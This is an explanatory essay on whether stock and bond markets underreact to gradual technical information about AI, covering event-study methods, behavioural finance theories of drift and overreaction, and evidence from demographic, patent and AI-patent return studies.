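# Do financial markets underreact to slow-moving technical information about AI?

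## What it means for a market to underreact to technical news

A market underreacts to news when the price moves in the right direction but not far enough, then keeps moving the same way over the following weeks or months. Underreaction conflicts with the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can use that information to earn unusual returns. Economists have argued over this conflict since the late 1960s, mostly using company earnings as evidence. AI is a harder case because much of what engineers know about it reaches the public in small pieces, through papers, patents, test scores and falling costs. Investors who trade on an earnings report within seconds may react more slowly to a gradual trend.

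The answer also matters outside investing because some forecasters try to infer AI timelines from asset prices. An AI timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy or human prospects as much as the industrial revolution did. Calm prices are some evidence that such AI is a long way off if investors absorb technical knowledge promptly, but much weaker evidence if they absorb it late.

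### Abnormal returns, event studies and drift

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to any one company, so a researcher first has to separate the effect of the news from everything else. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) defines the abnormal return as the actual return minus the return one would have expected without the event. If a chipmaker's shares rise 5% on a day when their usual relation to the wider market implies a 1% rise, the abnormal return is 4%.

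An event study measures abnormal returns in a fixed window around dated events. MacKinlay illustrates the method with 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index between 1989 and 1993. An announcement counts as good or bad news if earnings are more than 2.5% above or below the average analyst forecast. That gives 189 good announcements, 238 bad ones and 173 in between. MacKinlay estimates each stock's normal behaviour over 250 trading days, then follows its abnormal returns from 20 days before the announcement to 20 days after. Averaging over many announcements cancels most of the noise.

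If investors price the news at once, the average abnormal return jumps on the day and then stays flat. If the price keeps moving in the direction of the news, economists call this drift. The standard example comes from earnings. Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny (1998), in *A model of investor sentiment*, cite evidence that the stocks with the highest earnings surprises beat those with the lowest by a risk-adjusted 4.2% over the next 60 trading days. They define underreaction as a higher average return in the period after good news than in the period after bad news.

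Overreaction is the opposite mistake. The price moves too far and later reverses, as when shares jump 15% on a product launch and then lose a third of the gain. Barberis and colleagues define overreaction more narrowly, in terms of runs of news. In their account, a long string of good announcements makes investors too optimistic, and returns over the next three to five years are disappointing.

Campbell (2014) notes in *Empirical Asset Pricing* that many events move prices immediately, with no drift afterward. He adds that the drift after earnings announcements has weakened in recent years, perhaps because traders learned to exploit it.

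### A discovery worth 10%

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and its engineers publish a discovery that makes the company worth 10% more. For simplicity, assume the normal return is zero. The price could jump straight to $110, rise by $2 a month for five months, or overshoot to $115 and then fall back to $110.

| Path | Price after the news | First return | Total later return |
|---|---|---|---|
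| At once | $110, then no change | +10% | 0% |
| Five steps | $102, $104, $106, $108, $110 | +2% | +7.8% |
| Overshoot | $115, then $110 | +15% | −4.3% |

The last column, which matters most, gives the profit of somebody who reads about the discovery after the first price move and then buys. If the market is efficient, that buyer earns no unusual profit, because the news is already in the price. If the market underreacts, the buyer can still profit from the old news, and if it overreacts, the buyer loses money.

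A researcher running an event study who looks only at the first price move, shown in the middle column, would value the discovery at 10%, 2% or 15%, and would be right only where investors priced it at once. MacKinlay acknowledges that the method measures economic impact only on the assumption that rational investors put the news into the price immediately.

Real prices are also far noisier than these. If a stock typically moves 10% in a month for unrelated reasons, nobody will notice a 2% step. Averaging over 100 comparable, unrelated discoveries reduces the typical error to 1%, so a 2% step begins to stand out. Underreaction is therefore a claim about averages, and one company's share price can hardly establish it.

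Compounding can create the appearance of drift where there is none. Fama (1998), in *Market efficiency, long-term returns, and behavioral finance*, gives the example of a firm that gains 10% in the year after an event while comparable firms gain nothing. All of them then double over the next four years. An investor who held the firm's stock throughout is 20 percentage points ahead (2.2 minus 2.0), up from 10 after the first year, even though the firm did not outperform after that year. Long-run returns measured this way can therefore suggest that investors were slow to price a discovery they had priced promptly.

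### News with a date and news without one

Slow-moving technical information is public technical knowledge that accumulates in small steps over months or years, with no single announcement revealing most of it. The clearest example is a steady trend in costs or in scores on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems). If the cost of running a model falls 5% a month, it is 46% lower after a year, though probably no single month's drop made headlines. Event studies measure how prices change around a specific date, so they can't be used on a trend that has no such date.

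When investors expect a trend to continue, its continuation is not news, and the price should already reflect it. Only investors who keep expecting the trend to stop will be surprised in the same direction month after month, and their surprise would show up as drift in the price. So a share price that kept rising while costs kept falling does not by itself demonstrate underreaction, because one also has to know what investors expected.

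A patent grant has a date and a named owner, so researchers can sort companies by their patents and track their returns. But the grant date is an imprecise measure of when the information reached investors, because the invention is older than the grant, the application has often been public for some time, and the patent's worth may become clear only years later.

The release of a new AI model is the closest equivalent to an earnings announcement because it has a date, a company and, within hours, test results from outsiders. Leaks and previews still reveal some of the information early, which is one reason MacKinlay recommends looking at returns before an event as well as after. A flat price on release day is also ambiguous, because investors may have ignored the model or may have already expected it from the trend.

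The closest well-studied parallel to slow-moving technical information is demographic data. The size of a birth cohort makes later demand for toys, beer, life insurance and nursing homes predictable years in advance. The figures are public and have no announcement day. In *Demographics and Industry Returns*, DellaVigna and Pollet (2007) found that distant, forecastable shifts in demand predicted stock returns, and they offer a model in which investors neglect the far future. They also discuss another explanation, that the returns may compensate investors for a risk their measures leave out.

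### Error, or pay for risk

That alternative affects every test of market efficiency, and economists call it the joint-hypothesis problem. Calling a return abnormal requires a model of normal returns. In a 1976 textbook that Campbell quotes, Fama wrote, "Some model of market equilibrium, however simple, is required." Each test therefore tests both the market's efficiency and the model of normal returns, and a failed test does not show which was wrong.

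If shares in companies with many AI patents returned 6% a year more than other shares, investors might have been slow to see what the patents were worth. Or these companies might fare worst in recessions, and the extra 6% might be the return investors require for taking that risk. The returns would be equally predictable either way. The Capital Asset Pricing Model, which Institutional Investor's *The great divide over market efficiency* uses as its example, ties a stock's expected return only to its sensitivity to the overall market. A researcher who relies on that model will mistake compensation for any other kind of risk for an error by investors.

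Errors in the model of normal returns matter more over longer periods. Over a few days the normal return is close to zero, so a faulty model of it does little harm. Over years, as Fama points out, the error grows in proportion to the number of months, while random noise grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose the model is off by 0.25% a month and the monthly noise is 1%. After four months the false drift is half a standard error, too small to report. After 64 months it is two standard errors, the usual threshold for a publishable finding. Researchers studying slow-moving information have to use long horizons like these.

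The choice of comparison companies can greatly change a study's result, as research on new listings shows. Loughran and Ritter found that an investor who bought every new US listing had, five years later, about 70% as much wealth as one who bought established companies of the same size. Fama reports that this shortfall disappeared when Brav and Gompers also matched the companies on the ratio of accounting value to market value. New listings were mostly small growth companies, and small growth companies in general had done badly. Companies with many AI patents probably share other traits too, so a study that compares them with the wrong peers could overstate or understate the returns associated with the patents.

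Fama goes further and argues that apparent underreaction is about as common as apparent overreaction, as chance would produce. He also argues that most long-run anomalies fade under reasonable changes of method. Barberis and colleagues find the patterns too regular to be due to chance. They report that the risk model Fama built with Kenneth French can explain why returns reverse over several years but not why they continue in the same direction over several months. Underreaction over months therefore has firmer support than most anomalies, though that support comes largely from earnings and other company news released on a known date.

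### Judging old prices after the fact

A price can turn out to be wrong even though it was fair when investors set it. Suppose five companies each have a 20% chance of making a discovery that would raise the value of their shares by 10%. Each share is worth $100 without the discovery, so a fair price today is $102. Four of the projects fail, and those shares fall to $100. The fifth project passes a series of tests that raise its chance of success from 20% to 40% and eventually to 100%, so its share price rises from $102 to $104, $106, $108 and finally $110.

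The winner's chart is identical to the five-step path in the table, but the market did not underreact. Each rise was a response to a test that could have failed, and an investor who bought one share of each company paid $510 and ended with $510.

If we pick out a successful technology afterwards, its investors will seem to have been slow to grasp the obvious. This mistake is easy to make with AI because its success is so conspicuous, and we read old papers and share prices knowing what came later. A fair test would start with all the technologies that looked equally promising to informed people at the time, including those that came to little, such as the expert systems of the 1980s, which were also AI. It would then check whether the related shares were priced too low on average. Adding more AI companies to the sample may not help much, because most of their share prices rise together if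 AI does better than investors expected, so 50 companies may provide little more evidence than one.

### Yields and real interest rates

Bonds are relevant because their prices depend on what investors expect of the whole economy. A bond's yield is the annual return to a buyer who holds it to maturity, and it falls when the price rises. *What are corporate bonds*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the example of a ten-year bond that pays 4% interest. It yields 4.00% if bought at face value, 5.31% at 90% of face value and 2.84% at 110%.

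The real interest rate is the nominal rate minus inflation, so a 5% yield with 2% inflation is a real rate of about 3%. Investors can read it most directly from inflation-linked bonds, such as the TIPS sold by the U.S. Treasury. The principal of TIPS moves with inflation, and the Treasury pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted amount.

Changes in yields are usually small, so traders measure them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), the ten-year real yield rose 60 basis points, from 2.04% in May 2026 to 2.64% in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reports that it stood at 2.91% on December 2. Government borrowing, central bank policy and expectations of growth can all move this yield, so the rise alone doesn't show that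 investors have changed their view of AI.

### Two separate questions

Two questions are easy to confuse: whether investors are slow to price technical facts about particular companies into their stocks, and whether prices in the economy as a whole reveal when transformative AI will arrive. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish study the second question using long-term real interest rates, which they argue should rise at the prospect of such AI.

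Evidence that individual stocks react slowly to news would not show that interest rates are wrong, because studies of stocks mostly compare companies with one another. If investors undervalue one company's patents by $10 billion and overvalue its rivals by the same total amount, researchers will find drift in each share price even though investors value the industry as a whole correctly.

Even if individual stocks react promptly to news, interest rates could still be wrong. Suppose every investor believes that transformative AI is 50 years away, but the technical evidence points to 15. Investors could still rank today's chipmakers sensibly and respond to each model release within minutes. An event study would not detect the error, because the same mistaken belief affects all the prices.

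Even a share price that reflects news correctly and promptly is a poor guide to AI timelines. Chow and colleagues point out that a chipmaker's high share price can reflect only the futures in which AI goes well, since shares are worth nothing if AI causes human extinction. Good outcomes may not raise share prices either if interest rates also rise, because higher rates make future profits worth less today. A company that will pay $5 a year forever is worth $100 at an interest rate of 5%. If AI doubles the payment to $10 and the interest rate also doubles, to 10%, the company is still worth $100.

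The two questions also differ in how much evidence researchers can ever gather. Barberis and colleagues take most of their evidence from comparisons between stocks. They say little about the returns of whole stock and bond markets because those data generally contain too little information to reject efficiency. A study of patents can use thousands of grants and follow each for a year or two. A study of timelines can observe only one world economy, and a 30-year forecast takes up to 30 years to check.

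## Why theory expects slow information to be priced late, and when it does not

Economists have several explanations for why investors might take months or years to price technical information. Investors may fail to learn from one another's trades, look only a few years ahead, overlook small items of news or misjudge unfamiliar ideas. Better-informed traders could profit from any of these mistakes, so economists also have to explain why those traders don't correct the price.

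### News that spreads from one group to the next

In Hong and Stein (1999), *A Unified Theory of Underreaction, Momentum Trading, and Overreaction in Asset Markets*, the basic investors are "newswatchers", who study a company closely but ignore its share price. Hong and Stein divide the newswatchers into z equal groups and each item of news into z parts. In the first period each group sees a different part. The parts then rotate, so each group sees a second one, and after z periods everybody has seen everything. The price at time t is:

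P(t) = D(t) + [(z − 1)ε(t+1) + (z − 2)ε(t+2) + … + ε(t+z−1)] / z − θQ

D(t) is the value implied by all the news that everybody has already seen. Each ε is an item of news that is still spreading, and its weight is the share of its parts that a typical investor has seen. The last term, θQ, is a constant discount for the risk of holding the shares. With four groups the equation becomes:

P(t) = D(t) + [3ε(t+1) + 2ε(t+2) + ε(t+3)] / 4 − θQ

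Suppose a chipmaker finds a cheaper way to make its chips, which adds $8 to the value of each share. The evidence comes in four parts: a conference paper, a supplier's order book, a customer's test and some factory data. In the first week, a different quarter of the investors knows each part. The parts may be worth different amounts, but they add up to $8, so investors raise their valuations by $2 on average and the price rises by $2. It rises by another $2 in each of the next three weeks, then stops. Someone who bought after the first rise would gain $6 a share.

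Such a market would be very easy to predict. Each week's price change reflects four items of news, three of which also moved the price the week before, so the correlation between one week's change and the next would be 0.75, far higher than in real share prices.

The result depends on newswatchers not learning from prices. If they inferred from the price what the other groups knew, the whole $8 would be in the price in the first week. Hong and Stein defend the assumption by arguing that these investors are fully occupied with working out what the news means. That is plausible for some analysts, but many professional investors watch prices all day, so Hong and Stein add a second group.

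These are momentum traders, who look only at the latest price change and buy if the price has risen. They speed up the initial rise. But they can't tell whether a rise comes from fresh news or from earlier momentum traders, so the last of them buy at prices that are already too high. In Hong and Stein's main simulation, news takes 12 months to spread and momentum traders hold their shares for 12 months. The price peaks a year after the news begins to spread, by which time it has risen 34% more than the news justified. The $8 discovery would add almost $11 to the share price before the excess wore off.

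News with a known date is less likely to cause this overshoot. Momentum traders can buy just after an announcement and then stop, so the price may drift up to the right level without passing it. A trend in costs or test scores has no such date. On this theory, a gradual AI trend is more likely than a model release to end in overpricing.

Many AI results reach everybody at the same moment, but investors' judgments of what they mean for a company's value can still spread slowly. Hong and Stein argue that investors need private knowledge to turn a public figure into a valuation. For example, anyone can read that the cost of running a model has halved, but few people know what this will do to a cloud company's profits.

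The theory predicts more drift in the shares of companies whose news spreads slowly. Hong and Stein tested this with Terence Lim. They measured how fast a company's news spreads by the number of analysts who follow it, adjusted for the company's size. Returns continued in the same direction for up to about two years in companies with few analysts, and for less than one year in companies with many. If the same holds for AI, researchers should find less drift at the large chip and cloud companies than at their small suppliers.

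### Profits beyond the years investors study

Information can also be old and widely known but concern a time that investors haven't begun to think about. *Attention, Demographics, and the Stock Market* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2005) gives the example of school buses. If a large number of children were born in 2004, they would need buses in 2010. Investors who looked six years ahead would bid up the shares of bus makers in 2004, those who looked four years ahead would do so in 2006, and those who waited for the profits to appear would do so in 2010.

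In the model, investors correctly forecast profits for the next h years, their attention horizon. For later years they use a rule of thumb, which mixes a fixed guess with average profits over the last few years they have studied. Each year, one more year comes within the horizon, and the price changes if profits for that year differ from what the rule implied.

With the fixed guess alone, the predictable extra return is ρ^h times the gap between the newly visible year's profitability and the guess, where ρ is a discount factor slightly below 1 and h is the horizon in years. For example, if h is 5, ρ is 0.95 and an industry's return on shareholders' capital will be four percentage points above the guess in a single year, its shares will beat the market by about 3.1% (0.95⁵ × 4%) in the year when those profits become visible.

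Investors who extrapolate may also overreact. In the extreme case, they assume every later year will resemble the last one they studied. At the same discount factor, the price then moves about 20 times as much, and it falls back when they see that the following year is ordinary. Investors with a short attention horizon can therefore miss a distant change and later treat a temporary boom as permanent.

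DellaVigna and Pollet base their estimate of investors' horizon partly on the fact that fewer than 10% of the companies in a large database had earnings forecasts more than four years ahead. A horizon of about five years also fits their evidence on stock returns. They acknowledge that horizons must vary among investors, which would spread the price response over several years.

The theory applies only where a change in demand affects profits. If competitors can enter an industry freely, they will expand until the extra profit is gone, and a correct share price will hardly move. This matters for AI because falling costs may benefit AI companies' customers more than their shareholders, in which case a share price that does not reflect the trend could be correct.

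Where profits do last, the model predicts roughly when investors will react. If public evidence in 2026 pointed to a surge in AI profits in 2036, investors with a five-year horizon would not start pricing it in until about 2031. They would respond at once to a product launch expected to raise next year's earnings.

### Signals too small to notice

A test score that rises by one point a month may not prompt anyone to trade, even if a jump of 12 points would make headlines. *Frog in the Pan* (Da, Gurun and Warachka, 2014) builds a theory on this difference. The title refers to the tale of a frog that leaps out of boiling water but stays in a pan that heats up slowly.

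In their model, a fraction m of investors ignore any signal smaller than a threshold k until the following period, when the company's true value is revealed, while the other investors account for every signal immediately. The first price therefore equals the value of all the signals minus m times the sum of the small ones. If half the investors ignore signals worth less than $1, a single signal worth $10 raises the price by $10 at once. Twenty signals worth 50 cents each also add up to $10, but they raise the price by $5 at first and by another $5 in the following period.

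The strength of momentum in the model, measured as the covariance between the first and second price changes, is m(1 − m)Nk³/3L, where N is the number of signals and L is the largest size a signal can have. Because the threshold k is cubed, doubling it makes momentum eight times as strong.

If every investor ignores small signals, m is 1 and the formula gives zero momentum, even though underreaction is at its maximum. Small signals did not affect the first price change, so that change cannot predict the second. A researcher who looked for underreaction only by testing whether past returns predict later ones would miss a technical trend that nobody had begun to price.

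To test the theory, Da and colleagues compared shares that had reached similar returns over the past year by different routes. They classed information as continuous if the price had moved on most days in the same direction as the year's return, and as discrete if a few large moves accounted for the return. Buying past winners and selling past losers earned 5.94% over the next six months after continuous information and lost 2.07% after discrete information. The gains after continuous information did not reverse in the long run, which fits simple inattention better than the overshooting in Hong and Stein's model.

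The authors inferred the flow of information from daily returns, so their test covers only information that had already begun to move prices. They obtained similar results using changes in analysts' forecasts instead. In *A frog in every pan*, Xiang, Song and colleagues (2022) found the same contrast among companies with economic ties. Investors reacted slowly to a related company's news when it arrived continuously, but priced it quickly when it arrived in large amounts. By analogy, the share prices of an AI company's suppliers might react late to a gradual improvement at that company.

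Researchers can now sometimes observe investors' attention directly. *Limited Consideration Sets and Financial Decision-Making* (Imas, Jin and Lü, 2026) uses records of every asset page that more than 13,000 retail investors opened on a Chinese financial platform. Such records could show whether minor technical news leads investors to look up a company. They would be less informative about the large funds that may set its share price.

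### Ideas that are hard to judge

Investors may notice a discovery and still not know how unusual it is. Lyu and Xu (2024), in *Taking the Road Less Traveled*, count a patent as novel if its text has little in common with patents filed in the previous five years. Investors could in principle make that comparison on the day the patent office issues the patent, but the comparison is difficult, so investors in the model have only a noisy impression of its novelty.

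Sensible investors shrink a noisy impression of a patent's novelty towards the average. Let σ² be the variance of novelty across patents, on a logarithmic scale, and ν² the variance of the error in investors' impressions. Investors then give the impression a weight of σ²/(σ² + ν²) and give the remaining weight to the average. If the typical error is twice as large as the typical difference between patents, the weight on the impression is only one-fifth. Investors will then judge a patent that is 10 units more or less novel than average to be, on average, only 2 units more or less novel.

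The error shrinks gradually with further impressions. In this example, the weight after n independent impressions is n/(n + 4), so it reaches one-half after four impressions and 80% after 16.

Lyu and Xu assume that novel patents are worth more. Investors can hardly tell companies with novel patents from imitators, so the first price jump is similar for both. Shares of companies with novel patents are therefore too cheap at first and drift up, while imitators' shares are too expensive and drift down. These errors should be larger and last longer where investors' impressions are noisier, for instance in companies with many retail shareholders. Lyu and Xu report stock returns that fit these predictions.

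This theory doesn't imply that investors undervalue innovation as a whole, since the two errors can offset each other. To profit from the errors, a trader would need a better measure of novelty than other investors have, because those investors make good use of their impressions.

Corrections may also come suddenly. In *Simple Forecasts and Paradigm Shifts* (Hong, Stein and Yu, 2007), investors forecast with one simple model at a time and replace it only after it has done badly for a while. Investors who believe AI progress always stalls might dismiss repeated good results, then change their minds and revalue every AI company at once. Prices could then move far more than that day's news seemed to warrant.

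### Why informed traders may not correct the price

Arbitrage is trading to profit from a wrong price, which also helps to correct it. In textbooks it requires no capital and carries no risk. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows that in practice it can require capital and carry risk, using the example of two identical contracts to deliver German government bonds. One costs DM240,000 in London and the other DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys the first and sells the second will make DM5,000 when the prices meet, but has to deposit DM6,500 to open the trade. If the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, the trader must pay in another DM5,000. A trader who cannot raise the money has to close the position at a loss, despite being right about the prices.

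Professional traders mostly invest other people's money, and their clients cannot easily tell bad luck from bad judgment. Suppose a fund has put all of its $100 million into an underpriced share, and the share falls another 10%. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the fund then has $100 million minus *a* times $10 million, where *a* measures how strongly clients respond to losses. If *a* is 1, clients withdraw nothing and the fund has $90 million. If *a* is 2, they withdraw $10 million, leaving the fund with $80 million just when the share is cheapest. Managers who fear this will make smaller bets from the start.

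Holding a position for a long time may not be profitable even if the price never falls. In *Arbitrage Chains*, Dow and Gorton (1994) study traders who have private information about a distant event but must close their positions long before it happens. Such a trader profits only if another informed trader buys and pushes the price up before the first must sell, and that second trader will need a third. If holding the position costs $2 a share and the next trader's buying would raise the price by $10, the first trader needs more than a 20% chance that the next trader will buy in time. A longer chain of traders is less likely to be completed, so informed traders do not act until the event is close enough.

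This theory and the attention-horizon model predict nearly the same price path. In the attention-horizon model, investors have not thought about the distant event, whereas in this theory some of them know about it and choose to wait. A late rise in the price therefore can't show which explanation is correct, and DellaVigna and Pollet discuss fund managers' short horizons as an alternative explanation of their own results.

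Even traders with plenty of money and no impatient clients may not fully correct a pricing error, because a larger bet carries more risk. Hirshleifer, Hsu and Li's *Internet Appendix for "Innovative Originality, Profitability, and Stock Returns"* shows this in a model where investors can buy and sell short without restriction. The price is a weighted average of attentive and inattentive investors' beliefs. Attentive investors make money on average, but they don't bet enough to remove the error.

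### Why prices may be nearly right anyway

In the same model, a few specialists could largely determine the price even if most shareholders knew nothing about AI. Each group's weight is proportional to its share of all investors divided by the variance that remains in its forecast, so investors who are more certain count for more. Suppose 10% of investors follow the technical evidence. If the evidence removes half the variance in their forecast of a company's value, their weight in the price is 18%. If it removes 90%, their weight is 53%. If they are also ten times as willing to bear risk as other investors, their weight is 92%.

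By this reasoning, investors should price conclusive technical evidence more fully than suggestive evidence, since those who understand it will bet more on it. Similarly, in Hong and Stein's model, drift disappears only if fully informed traders have an unlimited appetite for risk. Otherwise, the price still moves too little at first and too far later.

In their classic paper *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that if prices already reflected all information, nobody could recover the cost of research, so nobody would do any. Prices must therefore be slightly wrong, by enough to reward the people who study them. But large errors attract more researchers, whose trades make the errors smaller. This gives a reason to expect errors to stay small where research is cheap compared with the possible profit.

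Research on the largest AI companies looks cheap by that standard. Many of the relevant papers are free, and a 1% error in the price of a company worth $1 trillion is $10 billion. A fund that captured a hundredth of that would earn $100 million, enough to pay 100 researchers $1 million each. The same research might not pay for itself at a small supplier worth $500 million, where a 1% error is only $5 million.

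Investors have less incentive to pay for research when the profit is far off. A fund might pay for a good forecast of next quarter's demand for chips but not for an equally good forecast for 2040, because its clients would withdraw their money before the fund profited from it. The case for prompt pricing is therefore strongest for large companies and near-term events.

### When investors react too much

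All of the main mechanisms so far begin with investors who respond too little to at least some news, but there are also good reasons to expect investors to respond too much. If they respond to long runs of good news as Barberis and colleagues describe, investors who underrated an AI trend in its first year could be overpaying by its fifth.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler argue that people usually know which way to revise a belief but not by how much, so they shrink their revisions towards a typical size. As a result, they revise too much in response to weak evidence and too little in response to strong evidence. For example, if a rumour about a new model justified raising its estimated chance of success from 50% to 52%, investors might raise it to 56%. If thorough testing justified raising it from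 50% to 95%, they might stop at 85%.

This appears to contradict the small-steps theory, in which investors ignore minor signals. Both could be true if investors overreact only to the minor signals they notice. They may miss a small monthly fall in computing costs, but notice an equally uninformative rumour and move the price too far.

How dramatic an event is may matter separately from how strong the evidence is. According to Lyu and Xu, research by Kwon and Tang shows that investors underreact to less extreme events and overreact to extreme ones. Under both accounts, investors should overreact to a spectacular demonstration that proves little. The accounts conflict when a result is both spectacular and conclusive, since investors should underreact to strong evidence but overreact to an extreme event.

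### Predictions for AI trends and announcements

The table applies each theory to a gradual trend, such as falling costs, and to a dated announcement, such as a model release. Both cases assume the news is good for the companies concerned.

| Theory | Gradual AI trend | AI announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual diffusion | Slow rise, then an overshoot and a fall; strongest where few analysts follow the company | Some drift, with less reason to overshoot |
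| Attention horizon | Little response until the profits are about five years away | Prompt response to near-term profits, none to distant ones |
| Small steps | Late rise that does not reverse | Prompt response if the news is large |
| Shrinkage of novelty | Shares of companies with new methods drift up; imitators' shares drift down | Similar first jumps, then the same divergence |
| Limits to arbitrage | Errors last longest when the payoff is distant | Errors last if correcting them is risky or costly |
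| Rewards for research | Little drift at large companies, more at small ones | Prompt response, especially at large companies |
| Overreaction | Overpricing after a long run of good results | Overshoot after weak or dramatic news; too small a response to strong but undramatic news |

Researchers can separate some of these theories by following prices for long enough. If AI shares rise for a year after a steady fall in costs, then lose part of the gain with no bad news, that would support gradual diffusion or overreaction. A lasting gain would fit the small-steps theory better. To test the shrinkage theory, researchers would have to compare companies with new methods against imitators, because the two errors could cancel in an average of all AI shares.

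A price that doesn't move during the trend is harder to interpret. Investors may have expected the trend, overlooked it, judged correctly that competition would pass the benefits to customers, or decided that it was too early to buy. The price would be the same in all four cases, but records of what investors read and forecast at the time would help to tell the cases apart.

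## Stock returns after demographic, patent and AI-patent information became public

Economists can test for slow pricing without knowing exactly when information reached the market. They sort companies by an old fact, such as the number of patents each received last year, and check whether it predicts abnormal returns.

### Demand that investors could foresee

DellaVigna and Pollet ran such a test on birth cohorts, using 48 US industries between 1939 and 2003. They forecast the size of each age group from population, birth and death figures, and used household surveys to estimate how much people of each age spend on each product. They combined the two into demand forecasts that an investor could have made at the time.

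Their main results cover the 20 industries whose forecast demand varied most in each year from 1974 to 2003. An extra percentage point of forecast annual demand growth predicted an increase of about 2.7 points in an industry's profitability, measured as its return on shareholders' capital.

Forecast demand growth five to ten years ahead predicted an industry's stock returns, but near-term growth did not. An extra percentage point a year of this distant growth predicted an extra 8.9% return over the following year. One point is a large difference in population data, and a more typical difference of 0.58 points predicted an extra return of about 5%. When DellaVigna and Pollet examined each future year separately, demand four to eight years ahead predicted returns, most strongly at seven years. This fits investors paying attention to only about the next five years.

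A trading strategy that bought industries with strong distant demand and sold short those with weak distant demand earned about 6% a year after adjusting for risk. It earned more than 8% in industries where a few companies dominate and close to nothing in the others, as one would expect if competition erodes the profits from higher demand.

The evidence comes from only a few waves of births, so it is weaker than 30 years of data from 20 industries would suggest. Controlling for influences common to all industries in a given year reduces the 8.9% to 6.9%, which is only marginally significant. The strategy earned 4% a year from 1939 to 2003 and 2.7% across all 48 industries, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. DellaVigna and Pollet also cannot rule out that the returns were compensation for risk.

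The demographic result may not carry over to AI. Forecasts of the size of age groups ten years ahead are accurate because most of the people in them are already alive. Nobody can forecast AI profits that well, so investors who give distant AI profits little weight may simply be cautious.

### Research records and novel patents

Patents allow a similar test of technical knowledge. Many patent studies examine whether investors notice the quality of a company's research as well as its cost.

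In *Misvaluing Innovation* (2013), Lauren Cohen, Karl Diether and Christopher Malloy estimated each company's research ability from how well its past R&D spending had predicted its sales growth. Among companies that spent heavily on R&D, a strategy of buying those with good records and selling short those with bad ones earned abnormal returns of about 11% a year. Companies with good records also later produced more patents and new products, so the records did help predict future innovation.

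Hirshleifer, Hsu and Li used patents to measure research quality. In *Innovative Efficiency and Stock Returns* (2013), they found that stock returns were later higher at companies with more patents, or more patent citations, per dollar of R&D. In their 2018 study of originality, they found the same at companies whose patents drew on a wider range of technologies. This effect was stronger where investors paid less attention to the company or found it harder to value.

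In *Technological Links and Predictable Returns* (2019), Charles Lee and colleagues studied how news spreads between companies that patent in the same fields. They found that if the shares of a company's technological peers rose in one month, its own shares tended to rise in the next. A strategy based on this pattern earned 1.17% a month before trading costs. The effect remained after they allowed for whole industries rising and falling together.

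Risk is harder to rule out, because companies that do productive research may share one that standard models miss. *Pricing Technological Innovators* (2023) gives some support for this possibility. It ranks companies since 1926 by recent patents per dollar of market value and finds shortcomings in how leading models explain innovators' returns.

Lyu and Xu found that investors undervalued the most novel patents and overvalued the least novel ones. From about 3.6 million US patents issued between 1926 and 2021, they sorted each month's patents into ten groups by novelty and followed the owners' stock returns for five years. Over the first three days, share prices rose by similar amounts whether the patent was novel or familiar. Shares of companies with patents in the most novel tenth then gained an extra 1.5% over about two years. Companies with patents in the least novel tenth had persistently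 lower returns than their other characteristics implied.

Lyu and Xu also checked whether companies with novel patents were riskier. Companies with familiar patents were more sensitive to the market, and option prices implied that investors expected their shares to be more volatile. A simple risk explanation requires the opposite. Lyu and Xu's own explanation, the supposed misjudgment of novelty, also has a gap, because analysts' earnings forecasts, which many investors use, were no more biased after novel patents than after familiar ones.

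They estimate that the most novel patents are worth about $10 million more to their owners than the least novel. But they use a method, developed by Leonid Kogan and colleagues, that infers a patent's value from the share price just after the patent is granted. If investors misjudge the patent's novelty at that point, the estimate will be wrong too. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation*, found that the method's errors are correlated with patents' true value, so the method can distort comparisons between valuable patents and ordinary ones.

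### Returns after AI patents

*Does Corporate Production of AI Innovation Create Value?* (Ahmadi, Kecskés and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) provides the most direct test for AI. It covers 10,362 listed US companies, excluding financial companies and utilities, with patents from 1990 to 2017 and returns from July 1991 to June 2019. It identifies AI patents using labels from a machine-learning model trained on US patent documents. In an average year, only about 10% of the companies received an AI patent.

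The US patent office generally announces grants on Tuesdays. In the week starting on a grant day, the average company with at least one new AI patent gained 0.064%. The cumulative gain reached 0.33% after four weeks and 1.17% after twelve. Later grants could have caused some of this apparent drift, because half of these companies received another AI patent within a week and 85% did within twelve weeks.

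To avoid this problem, Ahmadi and colleagues counted each company's AI patents over a full year, then waited at least six months before measuring returns. They compared about 100 companies with the most AI patents against about 700 that had received only non-AI patents. The first group's stocks returned 0.52% a month more after adjusting for risk, or about 6% a year. Across their tests, the researchers estimated the effect at about 5% a year for roughly three years. Sorting companies by their non-AI patents produced no reliable difference in returns.

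The 6.4 basis points are the response to one week's grants, while the 5% follows a whole year of them, so comparing the two directly exaggerates how much investors missed at first. A company that received AI patents every week would gain about 3.3% a year from first-week reactions alone. Investors may still have reacted too little.

The link between AI patents and returns also weakened when the authors controlled for company size, past returns, R&D spending and other characteristics. They measured AI patents in five ways, as a simple count and relative to each of four measures, such as total assets. Only the version relative to total assets predicted returns at the usual 5% significance level, and the coefficient on the simple count was almost zero.

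### Using tax credits to isolate the effect of AI

Simple patent counts can mislead, partly because cause and effect can run both ways. If investors expect a company to do well, it can raise money cheaply, spend more on research and receive more patents. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a source of variation in AI patents that should affect the company's results only through those patents.

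Their instrument combines two measures. The first is the research spending that federal and state tax credits would lead a company to undertake, which they estimated from the location of its inventors. They added up ten years of this spending, writing off 15% a year. The second is how far AI can replace or assist workers in the company's industry or its customers' industries. For this, they combined exposure scores from Felten, Raj and Seamans with employment figures from 1988 to 1990.

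If a state makes research cheaper, companies there do more of it for a reason unrelated to their own prospects. More of this extra research should go into AI in an industry where AI could help with much of the work than in one where it could help with little. Comparing the effect of cheaper research in the two industries can therefore separate the benefits of AI from those of research in general.

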